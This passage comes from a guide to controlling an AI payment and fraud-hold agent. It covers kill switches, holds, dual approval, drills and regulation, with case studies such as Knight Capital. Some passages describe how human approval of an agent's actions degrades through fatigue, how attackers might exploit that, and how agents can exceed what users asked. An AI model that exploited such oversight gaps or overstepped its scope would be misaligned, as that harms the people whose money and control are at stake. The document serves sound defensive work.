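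The clerks therefore need practice in paying by hand and a list of payments in order of deadline and cost, with collateral, wages and taxes ahead of ordinary invoices. They could then make the 90 most urgent payments in an hour and a half, which would avoid most of the harm even though 310 suppliers would have to wait.

The company can also limit the agent without stopping it. Meghji recommends four levels of control, from slowing the system down to a full stop. For the payment agent, they might look like this:

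| Level | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Send 6 payments a minute, down from 60 | The volume looks odd, but nobody has found an error |
| Constrain | Pay only suppliers whose bank details have not changed this year | The fault affects only new or altered records |
| Human in the loop | A clerk approves every payment | The records are sound, but the agent's drafts look doubtful |
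| Full stop | Turn off `PAYMENTS_ENABLED` | Wrong payments are going out, or nobody knows the cause |

The operator should be able to stop everything at once, then use the milder levels as she learns more and begins to restore service. Meghji says that a mature programme would never rely on "a single red button", but instant payments leave little time to choose the right level. At 14:00 the operator knew only that some account numbers were wrong. If she had cut the rate to six payments a minute, the company could still have sent up to $12,000 a minute to the wrong accounts while she investigated.

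The company should take some payments away from the agent altogether because missing them is so costly. Wages, taxes and loan interest go to known accounts on known dates, and the amounts vary within a narrow range. An ordinary scheduled program can make these payments under fixed rules, without a model, and keep running when someone turns the agent off. Collateral is harder because the amount can change every day. The company could fix the broker's account number and set a limit above which the treasurer has to send the money herself. The agent must not be able to change the program's payees or limits.

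An emergency stop is probably a better control than a default-off switch for these named payments. The fixed rules make a wrong payment unlikely, and a delay would do a lot of harm, so the payments should go ahead if the control can't be read. The company must still be able to stop them by hand, because a corrupt payroll file or a stolen bank credential would affect them too.

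## Holds: which setting is the safe one

Turning off `HOLDS_ENABLED` can let money out of the company, unlike turning off `PAYMENTS_ENABLED`, which keeps money in. With holds off, the agent cannot freeze an honest customer's money by mistake, but it also cannot stop a thief who has got into a customer's account and ordered a withdrawal.

The agent may not place a hold without permission, so a fraudulent withdrawal goes ahead unless somebody else stops it. The hold switch therefore fails closed on the agent's authority but open on fraud. The payment switch can't stop these withdrawals, because it controls only the supplier payments that the agent proposes, and customers order their own withdrawals.

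A company that leaves the hold switch off accepts some fraud it might have prevented, but if it turns the switch on, the agent will block some legitimate withdrawals. Which setting is safer depends on how often the agent is right and how much harm a wrongful hold does.

### When a hold is worth placing

The earlier condition for failing closed also works for a hold, with the harm of a wrongful hold, *H*, in place of the cost of delay:

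```
p × L > (1 − p) × H
```

Here *p* is the chance that the payment is fraudulent and *L* is the loss the hold would prevent. Rearranged, the rule is to hold the payment when *p* is greater than *H* / (*L* + *H*).

Suppose a customer requests a $1,000 withdrawal. If a two-hour delay would cost an honest customer $5 in inconvenience, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.5%. If the company instead freezes the account for two weeks, which would do an honest customer $500 of harm, the chance of fraud has to be above 33%. An alert with a 10% chance of being right would justify the delay but not the freeze.

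A short delay prevents a loss only if someone uses the time to check the payment. If analysts catch half of the fraudulent payments within two hours and the other half go out, *L* falls to $500 on average, and the threshold for the delay rises to about 1%.

### Why most flagged payments are legitimate

Fraud is rare compared with ordinary payments, so even a good detector can be wrong about most of the payments it flags. Suppose customers make one million payments, of which 0.05% are fraudulent. The agent catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments.

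| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 400 | about 5,000 | about 5,400 |
| Not flagged | 100 | about 994,500 | about 994,600 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 7% of the flagged payments are fraudulent. The agent still classifies 99.5% of all payments correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.95%. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a fraud detector, and a company buying one should ask what share of its alerts turn out to be fraud.

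With the earlier figures, the agent is worth using for a two-hour delay but not for a two-week freeze, even though its error rate is the same. A two-week freeze on every flagged customer would do $2.5 million of harm to honest customers and prevent at most $400,000 of fraud. A two-hour delay would do $25,000 of harm and prevent $200,000 of fraud if analysts uncovered half of the frauds in time.

The company can improve these odds by letting the agent hold only payments from a riskier group. Suppose 10,000 payments follow a recent change of bank details and 1% of them are fraudulent. At the same detection rates, the agent would flag 80 frauds and about 50 legitimate payments, so about 62% of its holds would be correct. In practice the figure would probably be lower, because honest customers who have just changed their details also look more suspicious than usual.

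### What a freeze does to customers

From at least 2011 until October 2016, Wells Fargo typically froze a customer's entire account, along with any others she held there, when it believed that one deposit was fraudulent. The bank relied largely on an automated system to pick out accounts for employees to review, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator.

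The freezes affected more than one million Wells Fargo customers. On average, they could not access their money for at least two weeks, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the balances. The bank was to pay them over $160 million, or about $160 each. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In announcing the order, the CFPB called the automated filter "faulty", but it did not publish how many of the suspect deposits were legitimate, so the case gives no false-positive rate to compare with the 0.5% in the example. The CFPB objected that the bank could often have held the suspect deposit without restricting the rest of the account. The order required the bank to do this where it was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

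Employees reviewed the flagged accounts, but the usual response was still a full freeze. Human review does little to limit the harm of a wrongful hold if the reviewer's usual tool blocks the whole account. Suppose a small firm has $60,000 in its account, of which $2,000 came from a suspicious cheque. A hold on the deposit leaves $58,000 for Friday's wages, while a freeze leaves nothing. The company's gate should therefore require the agent to specify a payment and an amount for each hold, and refuse any hold on a whole account.

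Singapore's parliament debated the same harm in September 2026, when the government asked for new powers to disable accounts linked to scams. He Ting Ru, an opposition member, warned that people might be unable to receive a salary or pay medical bills if the police froze their only account, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info*. She added that a small business might have to stop operating and leave its employees unpaid.

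Figures from an earlier Singaporean law suggest how quickly people need their money. By 15 February 2026, police had ordered banks to restrict the accounts of 12 people they believed were about to pay scammers. Ten of the 12 asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026).

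Missing a fraud can be just as serious. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, describes a 68-year-old man who believed he was working remotely for a real company. By the time officers reached him, he had sent the scammer about S$128,000, or 80% of his life savings, and was about to send S$64,000 he had borrowed. He never recovered the money he had sent. Goh, a minister in the home affairs ministry, put Singapore's scam losses at about S$2 million a day in the first half of 2026.

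### Four meanings of "off"

With the hold switch off, the company still has to decide what happens to a payment the agent has flagged. There are at least four possibilities.

| What happens when the switch is off | If the payment is fraudulent | If the payment is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| The payment goes out | The money leaves | No delay |
| A person reviews it | The money leaves unless she acts in time | No delay unless she stops it |
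| Fixed rules decide | The money stays if a rule matches | A delay if a rule matches |
| A short hold starts, then lapses | The money stays for a few hours | A delay of a few hours |

Releasing the payment is reasonable if the sums are small or the company can usually get the money back. It is a poor choice for large instant payments, which the company may never recover.

When an alert goes to an analyst, the withdrawal can either continue or wait for the review. In the company's present design, it continues. If it waits, every alert results in a hold, whatever the switch is set to. At five minutes each, the 5,400 alerts in the example would take 450 hours to review, so a company that makes withdrawals wait without hiring enough analysts imposes long holds on about 5,000 honest customers.

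Fixed rules don't depend on the model and produce the same answer every time. The company could delay any withdrawal over $1,000 for two hours if the customer's bank details changed within the past day. That rule would have delayed the large withdrawal in the earlier example. But fraudsters can learn the rule and wait a day, or withdraw $999 at a time.

A bad rule can also affect many people at once. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), police can order a bank to disable every account that meets certain conditions, such as a given number of transactions in a set period. If the police chose that number badly, the order could disable a busy market stall's account along with the scammers' accounts. Before using a new rule, a company should test it on last month's payments to see who it would have stopped.

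The last option, a short hold that expires, limits the harm to honest customers and gives an analyst time to act. But if the agent's alert starts the hold, the agent can still block money, so the switch isn't really off. The company should call that setting "limited" and require someone to turn it on, as with the agent's other powers.

For the company in the example, "off" should probably mean that fixed rules delay the few withdrawals that are plainly risky, and the agent's other alerts go to an analyst without stopping the payments. Once the company has measured how often the alerts are right, it can consider letting the agent place two-hour holds by itself.

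### Separate switches for placing, extending and releasing

`HOLDS_ENABLED` combines three powers that can go wrong in different ways. The company should replace it with three switches, all off at installation:

```
HOLD_PLACE_ENABLED = false
HOLD_EXTEND_ENABLED = false
HOLD_RELEASE_ENABLED = false
```

| Power | Harm if the agent uses it wrongly | What happens while it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Place | An honest customer can't use her money | Rules or people have to stop fraud |
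| Extend | A short delay becomes a freeze | The hold lapses on time unless a person extends it |
| Release | A thief receives the money | The hold lasts until it lapses or a person lifts it |

Releasing a hold, like making a payment, lets money leave. An agent that can release holds is also an obvious target for thieves, who could write to customer service posing as the account holder and tell a convincing story about a hospital bill. Goh told parliament that scammers already coach victims on what to say to bank staff, and expects them to coach the people who lend them accounts on how to win an appeal. The company should therefore keep release switched off even after letting the agent place short holds.

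A time limit on holds gives no protection if an agent can extend them without restriction. The agent could keep a customer's money for a week by renewing a two-hour hold 83 times. It could do the same by letting each hold lapse and placing another, so the gate has to treat a second hold on the same payment as an extension.

Singapore's bill also separates these powers. One section lets an officer disable an account for up to 30 days, another lets an officer cancel the order, and a third allows exceptions and a single extension of up to 30 days. The same division would work equally well if software held these powers.

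When a short hold reaches its time limit, ordinary code should end it without relying on the agent. Otherwise, a crash in the agent could leave customers without their money indefinitely. An automatic release could send money to a thief if no analyst has reviewed the case. The company can reduce that risk by putting the largest payments and those closest to their deadline at the top of the analyst's list.

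Turning off `HOLD_PLACE_ENABLED` should not release existing holds. If the agent had placed all 5,400 holds in the earlier example, releasing them together would let 400 fraudulent payments through, but leaving them in place would keep 5,000 honest customers waiting. An operator who turns the switch off because the agent has malfunctioned needs a list of the agent's current holds and enough analysts to review them before they expire.

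### Legal limits on holds

A switch controls what the software can do, but the company also needs a legal basis for holding customers' money. That basis may be a contract, a statute or an official order, and it usually limits how long the hold can last.

In the United States, Regulation CC sets deadlines for banks to make deposited money available to customers. A bank can extend a deadline for certain reasons, including reasonable cause to doubt that a cheque will clear, and must then tell the customer. According to the CFPB, Wells Fargo began holding single deposits under these rules instead of freezing accounts. The rules concern deposits, so they don't give a firm a reason to delay a withdrawal of money already available.

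Since 30 October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have been able to delay suspicious outgoing payments by up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline, which is the end of the next business day. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial conduct regulator, sets out the conditions in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024).

Suppose a British customer orders a payment on Monday to someone claiming to be her builder. Her bank may delay the payment only if, by the end of Tuesday, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than her. The delay can last until the end of Friday, and the bank may use it only to contact her or others who can help it decide whether to pay. If she proves on Wednesday morning that the builder is real, the bank has to send the money then.

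The FCA describes reasonable grounds as more than speculation but less than knowledge, with an objective factual basis. It sets no minimum percentage. It warns that an unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further, so an agent that reports only "unusual for this customer" has not shown reasonable grounds. The agent would need to record facts, such as a match between the payee's account and a recent fraud report.

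The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the customer has authorised. It excludes card payments started by a shop. It also excludes withdrawals by a thief who has taken over an account, because the customer never authorised them. Larger business customers can agree with their bank that the power will not apply. A gate must therefore check the type of payment and customer before it allows a hold on this basis.

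A British bank that uses the power owes its customer any interest and charges that result directly from the delay, including a third party's late fee, even if the bank never makes the payment. It does not owe her for wider losses, such as an investment she missed. A bank that counted only its own liability as *H* in the decision rule would place too many holds, because the customer's loss can be much larger.

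In Singapore, police decide when to impose the longer restrictions.

| Power | Who decides | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK payment delay | Bank or payment firm | End of the fourth business day after the order |
| Singapore restriction order | Police | 30 days, plus up to five extensions of 30 days each |
| Singapore account disabling order | Police | 30 days, plus one extension of up to 30 days |
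| Singapore voluntary block | Bank or other service provider | 30 days |

The restriction order protects a likely scam victim from her own payments. Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, an officer may issue one only if he reasonably believes that she will send money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect her. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) describes the order as a last resort, for use after other attempts to convince her have failed. By February 2026, two of the first 12 orders had been extended five times, the maximum allowed.

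The other two Singaporean powers come from the bill that parliament passed on 9 September 2026, which takes effect on a date the minister chooses. The voluntary block protects a bank from liability if it disables an account partly or wholly on the basis of information in a police order, provided the bank acts in good faith and with reasonable care. An alert from the bank's own model would not be enough by itself.

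The law requires some holds, and a default-off switch must not disable them. Sanctions laws require firms to freeze the assets of listed people and companies, even if a particular payment looks honest. In Singapore, a bank that fails without a reasonable excuse to carry out an account disabling order can be fined up to S$1 million. British firms have to comply with money-laundering law when they suspect that an account holds the proceeds of fraud, and the FCA treats that duty separately from the power to delay payments.

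The company should run these mandatory holds in separate code that neither the agent nor `HOLD_PLACE_ENABLED` can affect. If that code can't read the sanctions list, payments should wait for a person to check them. A mandatory hold ends when the legal reason for it ends or an authority permits a release, so it should not lapse after two hours as a fraud delay does.

### Telling the customer and hearing her objection

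A customer who finds money missing from her available balance may think someone has stolen it. In the UK, a bank that delays a payment must tell her why and what it needs from her. It must do this as soon as possible, and no later than the end of the business day after she ordered the payment. The FCA also thinks firms will probably need staff who can answer questions immediately, for example by phone.

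The bank should not notify her if its enquiries suggest she may be part of the fraud, or if the law forbids it to warn her. An agent that automatically explained every hold could break this rule by revealing an investigation. In such cases, the gate should hold back the message until a person with the right training decides what to send.

For other fraud delays, the company's notice should say how much is being held, when the hold ends and how to reach someone who can release it. That person should not simply ask the agent to assess the payment again. Bank of America took this risk in 2020, when it began to rely solely on an automated fraud filter to investigate errors reported by holders of its prepaid benefit cards, according to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* (2022). The bank used the filter for more than eight months, and the CFPB found that the bank's practices had kept Californians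 from receiving unemployment benefits at the height of the pandemic.

In Singapore, someone subject to a restriction order can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. Appeals against account disabling orders also go to the Commissioner or another senior officer. In both cases, the order stays in force during the appeal. Members of parliament asked for faster appeals, and one wanted a wrongly affected account restored within hours. Goh promised details before the new orders begin but did not commit to a deadline.

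A customer may need money before anyone can decide whether the hold was right. In Singapore, she can ask the police for living expenses without appealing against the order. Two members suggested a simpler default that would allow basic spending up to a daily limit and keep full freezes for clearly high-risk cases. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs had said in March that it would not prioritise graduated restrictions because banks would need to change their systems significantly. A company building a new hold system can include a spending allowance from the start, when it is much cheaper to add.

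A low number of complaints doesn't prove that holds are accurate. Goh reported only six requests for reconsideration after more than 70,000 orders to block websites in 2026, while defending using a computer program to issue such orders. The owners of wrongly blocked sites may not have known how to object or thought it was worth the effort. Customers who get their money back after two hours may also not complain.

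The FCA expects firms to record the reason for each delay, its length, and whether the payment eventually went out. A firm can use these records to replace the assumed 7% with its own figure. That figure will still be imperfect, because a customer under a scammer's influence may insist on a payment that the firm should have stopped. Analysts should call a random sample of customers a few weeks after the firm releases their payments and ask whether the money reached the person they meant to pay.

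## Who may turn a switch on, and how it is kept in working order

The company's records of past alerts can show how often its agent is right, but a person still has to decide whether that is good enough and turn the switch on. Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that one named person needs the authority to stop a failing system, because a committee tends to stall when speed matters most. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bankers, 34% chose kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk where their bank was least prepared. American Banker reported the survey in a headline as showing that 72% of banks lack kill switches or failure reporting, but that figure includes the 38% of respondents who chose failure reporting.

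### Before the switch goes on

The person who runs the work a switch affects should own the switch, because she bears the cost of both wrong and late payments. In the example, the head of accounts payable owns the payment switch and the head of fraud operations owns the hold switches. Frontier Enterprise's *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch?*, an opinion piece, recommends registering every agent with a named owner and a written scope, as a bank registers an employee.

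Duffus and May point out that when an outside vendor runs the agent, an owner at a bank can't take the vendor's system offline unless the contract gives the bank that right. A company can always stop payments at its own gate. It also needs a contract term that requires the vendor to tell it when the model changes, because test results from the old model are unreliable for the new one.

The written scope should be specific enough for a clerk to tell whether a payment falls inside it. For example, "invoices under $5,000 from these ten suppliers" is clear and the gate can enforce it, while "routine invoices" is too vague.

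The company should also set its pass mark before the dry run begins. Otherwise, someone under pressure to launch can decide after the fact that four errors are acceptable. By the earlier calculation, 3,000 dry-run payments without a wrong payee or amount would put the true error rate below about 0.1%. The sample needs to include duplicates and changed bank details, because ordinary electricity bills alone would be a weak test.

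The person who approves the launch should not have built the system. A builder wants to see it running and is likely to miss the same problems in review that they missed while building it. Unleash's *Designing secure kill switches for financial services* similarly recommends that an algorithm's developers be unable to change its switch in production without oversight.

### Two people to turn it on, one to turn it off

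Under dual control, the owner requests a specific change, naming the switch, scope, caps and expiry date. A second person sees exactly that request and approves or rejects it. Software must enforce this rule, including for administrators of the settings database, who could otherwise change the settings directly. The agent must not be able to request or approve a change, even under an invented identity like those in the British tests.

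Turning a switch off should usually take only one person. If the agent sends 60 wrong payments a minute, averaging $2,000 each, a ten-minute search for a second approver costs $1.2 million. An unnecessary stop mostly takes up some of the clerks' time. An on-call engineer should be able to stop payments at 3 a.m. without asking anyone, and her manager should not punish her for an honest false alarm.

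Unleash, a flag vendor, disagrees and recommends requiring two people to turn a switch either on or off, because attackers and malicious insiders could use a kill switch to shut down a business. It describes no case of this, but the danger is plausible. In the earlier collateral example, someone who stopped the payment at 4:55 p.m. could cost the company $40,000. A thief with an engineer's login could turn off `HOLD_PLACE_ENABLED` just before emptying customers' accounts.

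Requiring two people to stop holds would make that theft harder, but it would also let a faulty agent keep freezing honest customers' money while the engineer looked for a colleague. One person should probably be able to stop either payments or holds, with an immediate alert to the owner and the treasurer and a review by someone else within the hour. While holds are stopped, the fixed rules still delay the riskiest withdrawals, and changing those rules should require two people.

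### When approvers stop reading

Dual control depends on the second person reading what they approve, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. A payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank took several more hours to reverse a payment that any plausible cap on payment size would have blocked.

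*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of approvals by the AI company Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

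At the average rate, two reviewers working independently would together catch about 25% of dangerous requests. They would catch fewer if both misunderstood the system in the same way, as the three Citibank reviewers did before the Revlon payment. Anthropic used the study to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a clerk responsible for her employer's money may be more careful, though that doesn't explain why the testers got worse as they went on.

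Attackers could exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites researchers at Google DeepMind who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down. A fraudster might send an accounts department 80 harmless invoices before a forged one.

Adding warnings does not solve the problem. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered the figure in the wrong field and created a $444 billion order. A single pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, according to the FCA (2024). The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden.

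Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, nearly all of it through two hard limits, which the trader could not override. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares. The Bank of England found that the system had no hard limit on the order's total value. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million.

A company can respond by asking people to make fewer decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and shows that sending her every action can be less safe than sending only some. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of its plans. They may reject many of those plans for reasons other than safety, but they are evidently reading them.

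However, reducing the number of approval requests is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, while another set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

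The standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

The company's rules therefore need to settle most cases without a person. The gate can refuse unlisted suppliers and pay small, matching invoices within the caps. A clerk then sees only the day's total and the exceptions, such as a new account number or an unusual amount.

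The approval screen should show the approver what will happen to the money. Before the Revlon error, Citibank's final warning left out the total and the fact that principal would leave the bank, according to BTW Media. Rejecting a payment should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

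Sampling lets the company check the agent's work closely without checking all of it. If 1% of payments are wrong, someone who compares 50 randomly chosen payments a day with the original invoices has about a 40% chance of finding at least one error on the first day and about a 92% chance within five days. Sampling can therefore reveal a steady fault, but only after some wrong payments have been made.

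The company can plant errors to test the clerks who approve drafts, much as Anthropic's vendor did. Suppose it adds 20 bad drafts to the clerks' queue over a month and they catch 12, or 60%. If they also catch 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 in total, and about 20 got through. That estimate assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The gate must block every planted draft, even if a clerk approves it. The company should tell the clerks about the test, because it gives them another reason to read each draft.

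### Starting with ten suppliers

The first live permission should cover few suppliers and little money, and it should expire automatically. The company might choose ten suppliers whose bank details have not changed for a year and cap the agent at 20 payments and $20,000 a day. The cap on the number of payments prevents an agent stuck in a loop from sending thousands of tiny ones.

Most of the specific advice on starting in stages comes from companies that sell feature-flag software. LaunchDarkly's *5 Strategies to De-Risk Software Releases in Financial Services* (2024) recommends releasing a feature to small groups of users first. Unleash suggests turning a system back on for internal test accounts, then for 5% of traffic and then for 50%, but offers no evidence for those percentages.

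Starting small limits losses but provides little evidence of accuracy. An agent that makes 20 payments a day makes 200 in ten working days. Even if all 200 are correct, its true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. The company should therefore raise the caps gradually and keep sampling payments.

An expiry date two weeks away gives the owner a reason to review the results before she asks for a renewal. Daily renewals would give the second approver another routine request to approve without much thought.

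### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million after it reused an old flag. The account below follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It once had a feature called Power Peg, which a flag activated. Power Peg counted the shares traded so that the router would stop when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

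In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order programme that was due to begin on 1 August. Knight reused Power Peg's flag for the new feature and meant to delete the old Power Peg code. It began installing the new code in stages on its eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

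From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled.

Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders, and it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. New orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

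In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others, losing about $10 million a minute. It later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

A default-off switch would not have prevented this, because Knight wanted the new feature running that morning. Two approvers would probably also have turned it on, without knowing that the switch did something different on the eighth server. The staged installation didn't help, because the retail programme began on all eight servers on the same day. A hard limit on orders leaving the router could have contained the loss. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it.

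### Reusing, retiring and testing switches

A switch's name should never be reused for a different purpose. The company in the example has replaced `HOLDS_ENABLED` with three narrower switches. Suppose an engineer later uses the old name for something harmless, such as letting the agent draft letters about holds, and sets it to true. A forgotten server still running the old gate would then allow the agent to freeze accounts.

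To retire a switch, the company should turn it off, remove from every server the code that reads it, and confirm the removal before deleting the setting. If the code is still there, anyone who recreates the setting can use the switch again. The company should then add the switch's name to a list of names that nobody may reuse.

Each copy of the gate should report its version and the value it has read for every switch. Payments stay off until all copies report the same version and values. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have found the server Knight had missed and prevented the losses.

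After any change to the gate, engineers should test it with each switch on and off, including the switches for powers that nobody currently uses. The SEC thought a retest in 2005 could have revealed the fault in Power Peg.

During an incident, the operator should turn the switch off before anyone reinstalls an older version. Knight did the reverse.

After fixing a fault, the company should also check whether its other systems could cause similar errors. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

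### Logs, alerts and automatic stops

Every change to a switch needs a log entry with the names of the requester and approver, the time, and the values before and after. Unleash recommends logs that nobody can alter. A cheaper method is to make any alteration detectable by having the program calculate a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. An administrator could recalculate all the hashes to hide an edit, so the company should send the latest hash each day to an auditor whose records the administrator can't edit.

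Every minute, a separate program should check for any switch that is on without a current approval, turn it off and alert the owner. Each alert needs a named recipient who has to acknowledge it, as Knight's 97 emails show. If that person doesn't acknowledge it within five minutes, the program should call someone else.

Other automatic stops can respond to the payments themselves. The gate might turn payments off if the agent pays the same invoice twice, or if the bank reports a payment that the gate never released. Meghji told American Banker that most institutions using AI have no such "trip wires", so nobody would use the switch until the damage was done. An automatic trigger should be able to turn a switch off but not on.

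False alarms limit how sensitive the triggers can be. A test that runs every minute of an eight-hour day and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 runs will stop legitimate payments about every two days, and staff would soon be tempted to disable it. For doubtful signs, such as an unusually busy hour, the trigger can slow payments and alert a person.

### Drills

A drill should measure the time from the decision to stop payments until the last payment reaches the bank. Suppose the treasurer orders a stop at 10:00:00. The engineer spends over four minutes finding the right login, turns payments off at 10:04:40, and the bank receives the last payment at 10:04:46. At one payment a second, averaging $2,000, a real incident would have cost $572,000. The software's six-second delay accounts for only $12,000 of that, so the company should fix the login problem before it buys a faster flag service.

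Advice differs on where to hold drills. Unleash recommends holding them at least once a year in a test environment as large as the real one. It attributes the yearly minimum to "many compliance frameworks" but doesn't name any. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch "you haven't tested in production isn't a control".

The company can test a full-speed stop with the bank's test system, then stop a small live run of invoices that aren't due for a week. The live test may expose a new service that nobody connected to the switch, a problem Unleash warns about.

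Some drills should take place when the usual operator is away or the switch's dashboard is down. Clerks should make real payments by hand during each drill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee automated systems may gradually lose the skills to judge the systems' work.

### A sample policy for the two switches

This policy suits a company that pays a few dozen invoices a day and is just starting live use. Its figures are illustrative, and a larger company would need different caps. The policy excludes wages, taxes and legally required holds, which separate code handles.

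| Rule | Payments | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | `PAYMENTS_ENABLED` | `HOLD_PLACE_ENABLED` (the extend and release switches stay off) |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Head of fraud operations |
| Scope | Matching invoices from ten named suppliers | Two-hour holds on single withdrawals after a change of bank details |
| Evidence before "on" | 3,000 dry runs with no wrong payee or amount | At least 100 dry-run alerts, of which 30% or more were fraud |
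| Turning on | Owner requests and treasurer approves | Owner requests and head of customer service approves |
| Caps | $5,000 a payment, and 20 payments and $20,000 a day | 20 holds a day, and no hold on a whole account |
| Expiry | Two weeks, at 11:00 on a working day | The same, though existing holds keep their own time limits |
| Turning off | Owner, treasurer or on-call engineer, alone | Owner, duty analyst or on-call engineer, alone |
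| Automatic stop | A duplicate, or a payment missing from the gate's log | Fewer than 20% of the last 50 holds were fraud |
| While off | Clerks pay by hand, most urgent first | Fixed rules delay the riskiest withdrawals, and analysts review the rest |
| After a stop | Someone else reviews it within an hour, and restarting takes two people | The same, and analysts check every existing hold |
| Checks | 50 sampled payments a day (or all, if fewer), planted errors monthly, a drill every quarter | Follow-up calls to a sample of customers, a drill every quarter |

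Neither approver may be someone who built the agent. The same two approvers who turn on the switch must also approve any change to the policy, so an owner who is short of time can't raise her own caps by herself.

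## What regulators ask for and what banks do

Few of the controls in the sample policy are legal requirements. Financial regulators often require a firm to be able to stop an automated system, but none of the rules and guidance below requires a firm to keep an AI agent's payments or holds disabled until someone turns them on.

Most of the rules also apply only to financial firms. A manufacturer that pays its own suppliers through an agent falls outside nearly all of them. The company in the example keeps balances for customers, so in many countries it would need a licence as a payment or electronic-money firm, and some of the rules would then apply to it.

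### Trading rules

In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar platform, or that give customers access to one. Their systems must check each order before sending it and reject any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size outside set bounds, or looks like a duplicate. The firm must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

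The rule does not mention a kill switch. It relies on limits that work even if nobody has noticed a fault. Knight Capital lacked such limits in 2012. One provision resembles default-off because it restricts the systems that reach the market to people and accounts the broker has approved in advance, but it does not require separate approval for each new algorithm an approved trader uses.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 explicitly requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill functionality or constant contact with someone who does.

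Unlike a payment switch, kill functionality cancels orders that a trading firm has already sent. An order to buy shares at a certain price may wait at the exchange for hours, so there is often something left to cancel, which is not the case with an instant payment. The firm also has to stop the algorithm, which would otherwise send more orders.

Two other requirements in the same regulation come closer to default-off. Before a firm deploys or substantially changes a trading algorithm, someone designated by senior management must authorise it, and before deployment the firm must set limits on the algorithm's orders, positions and trading venues. The firm must also count how many times the algorithm has repeated its strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on.

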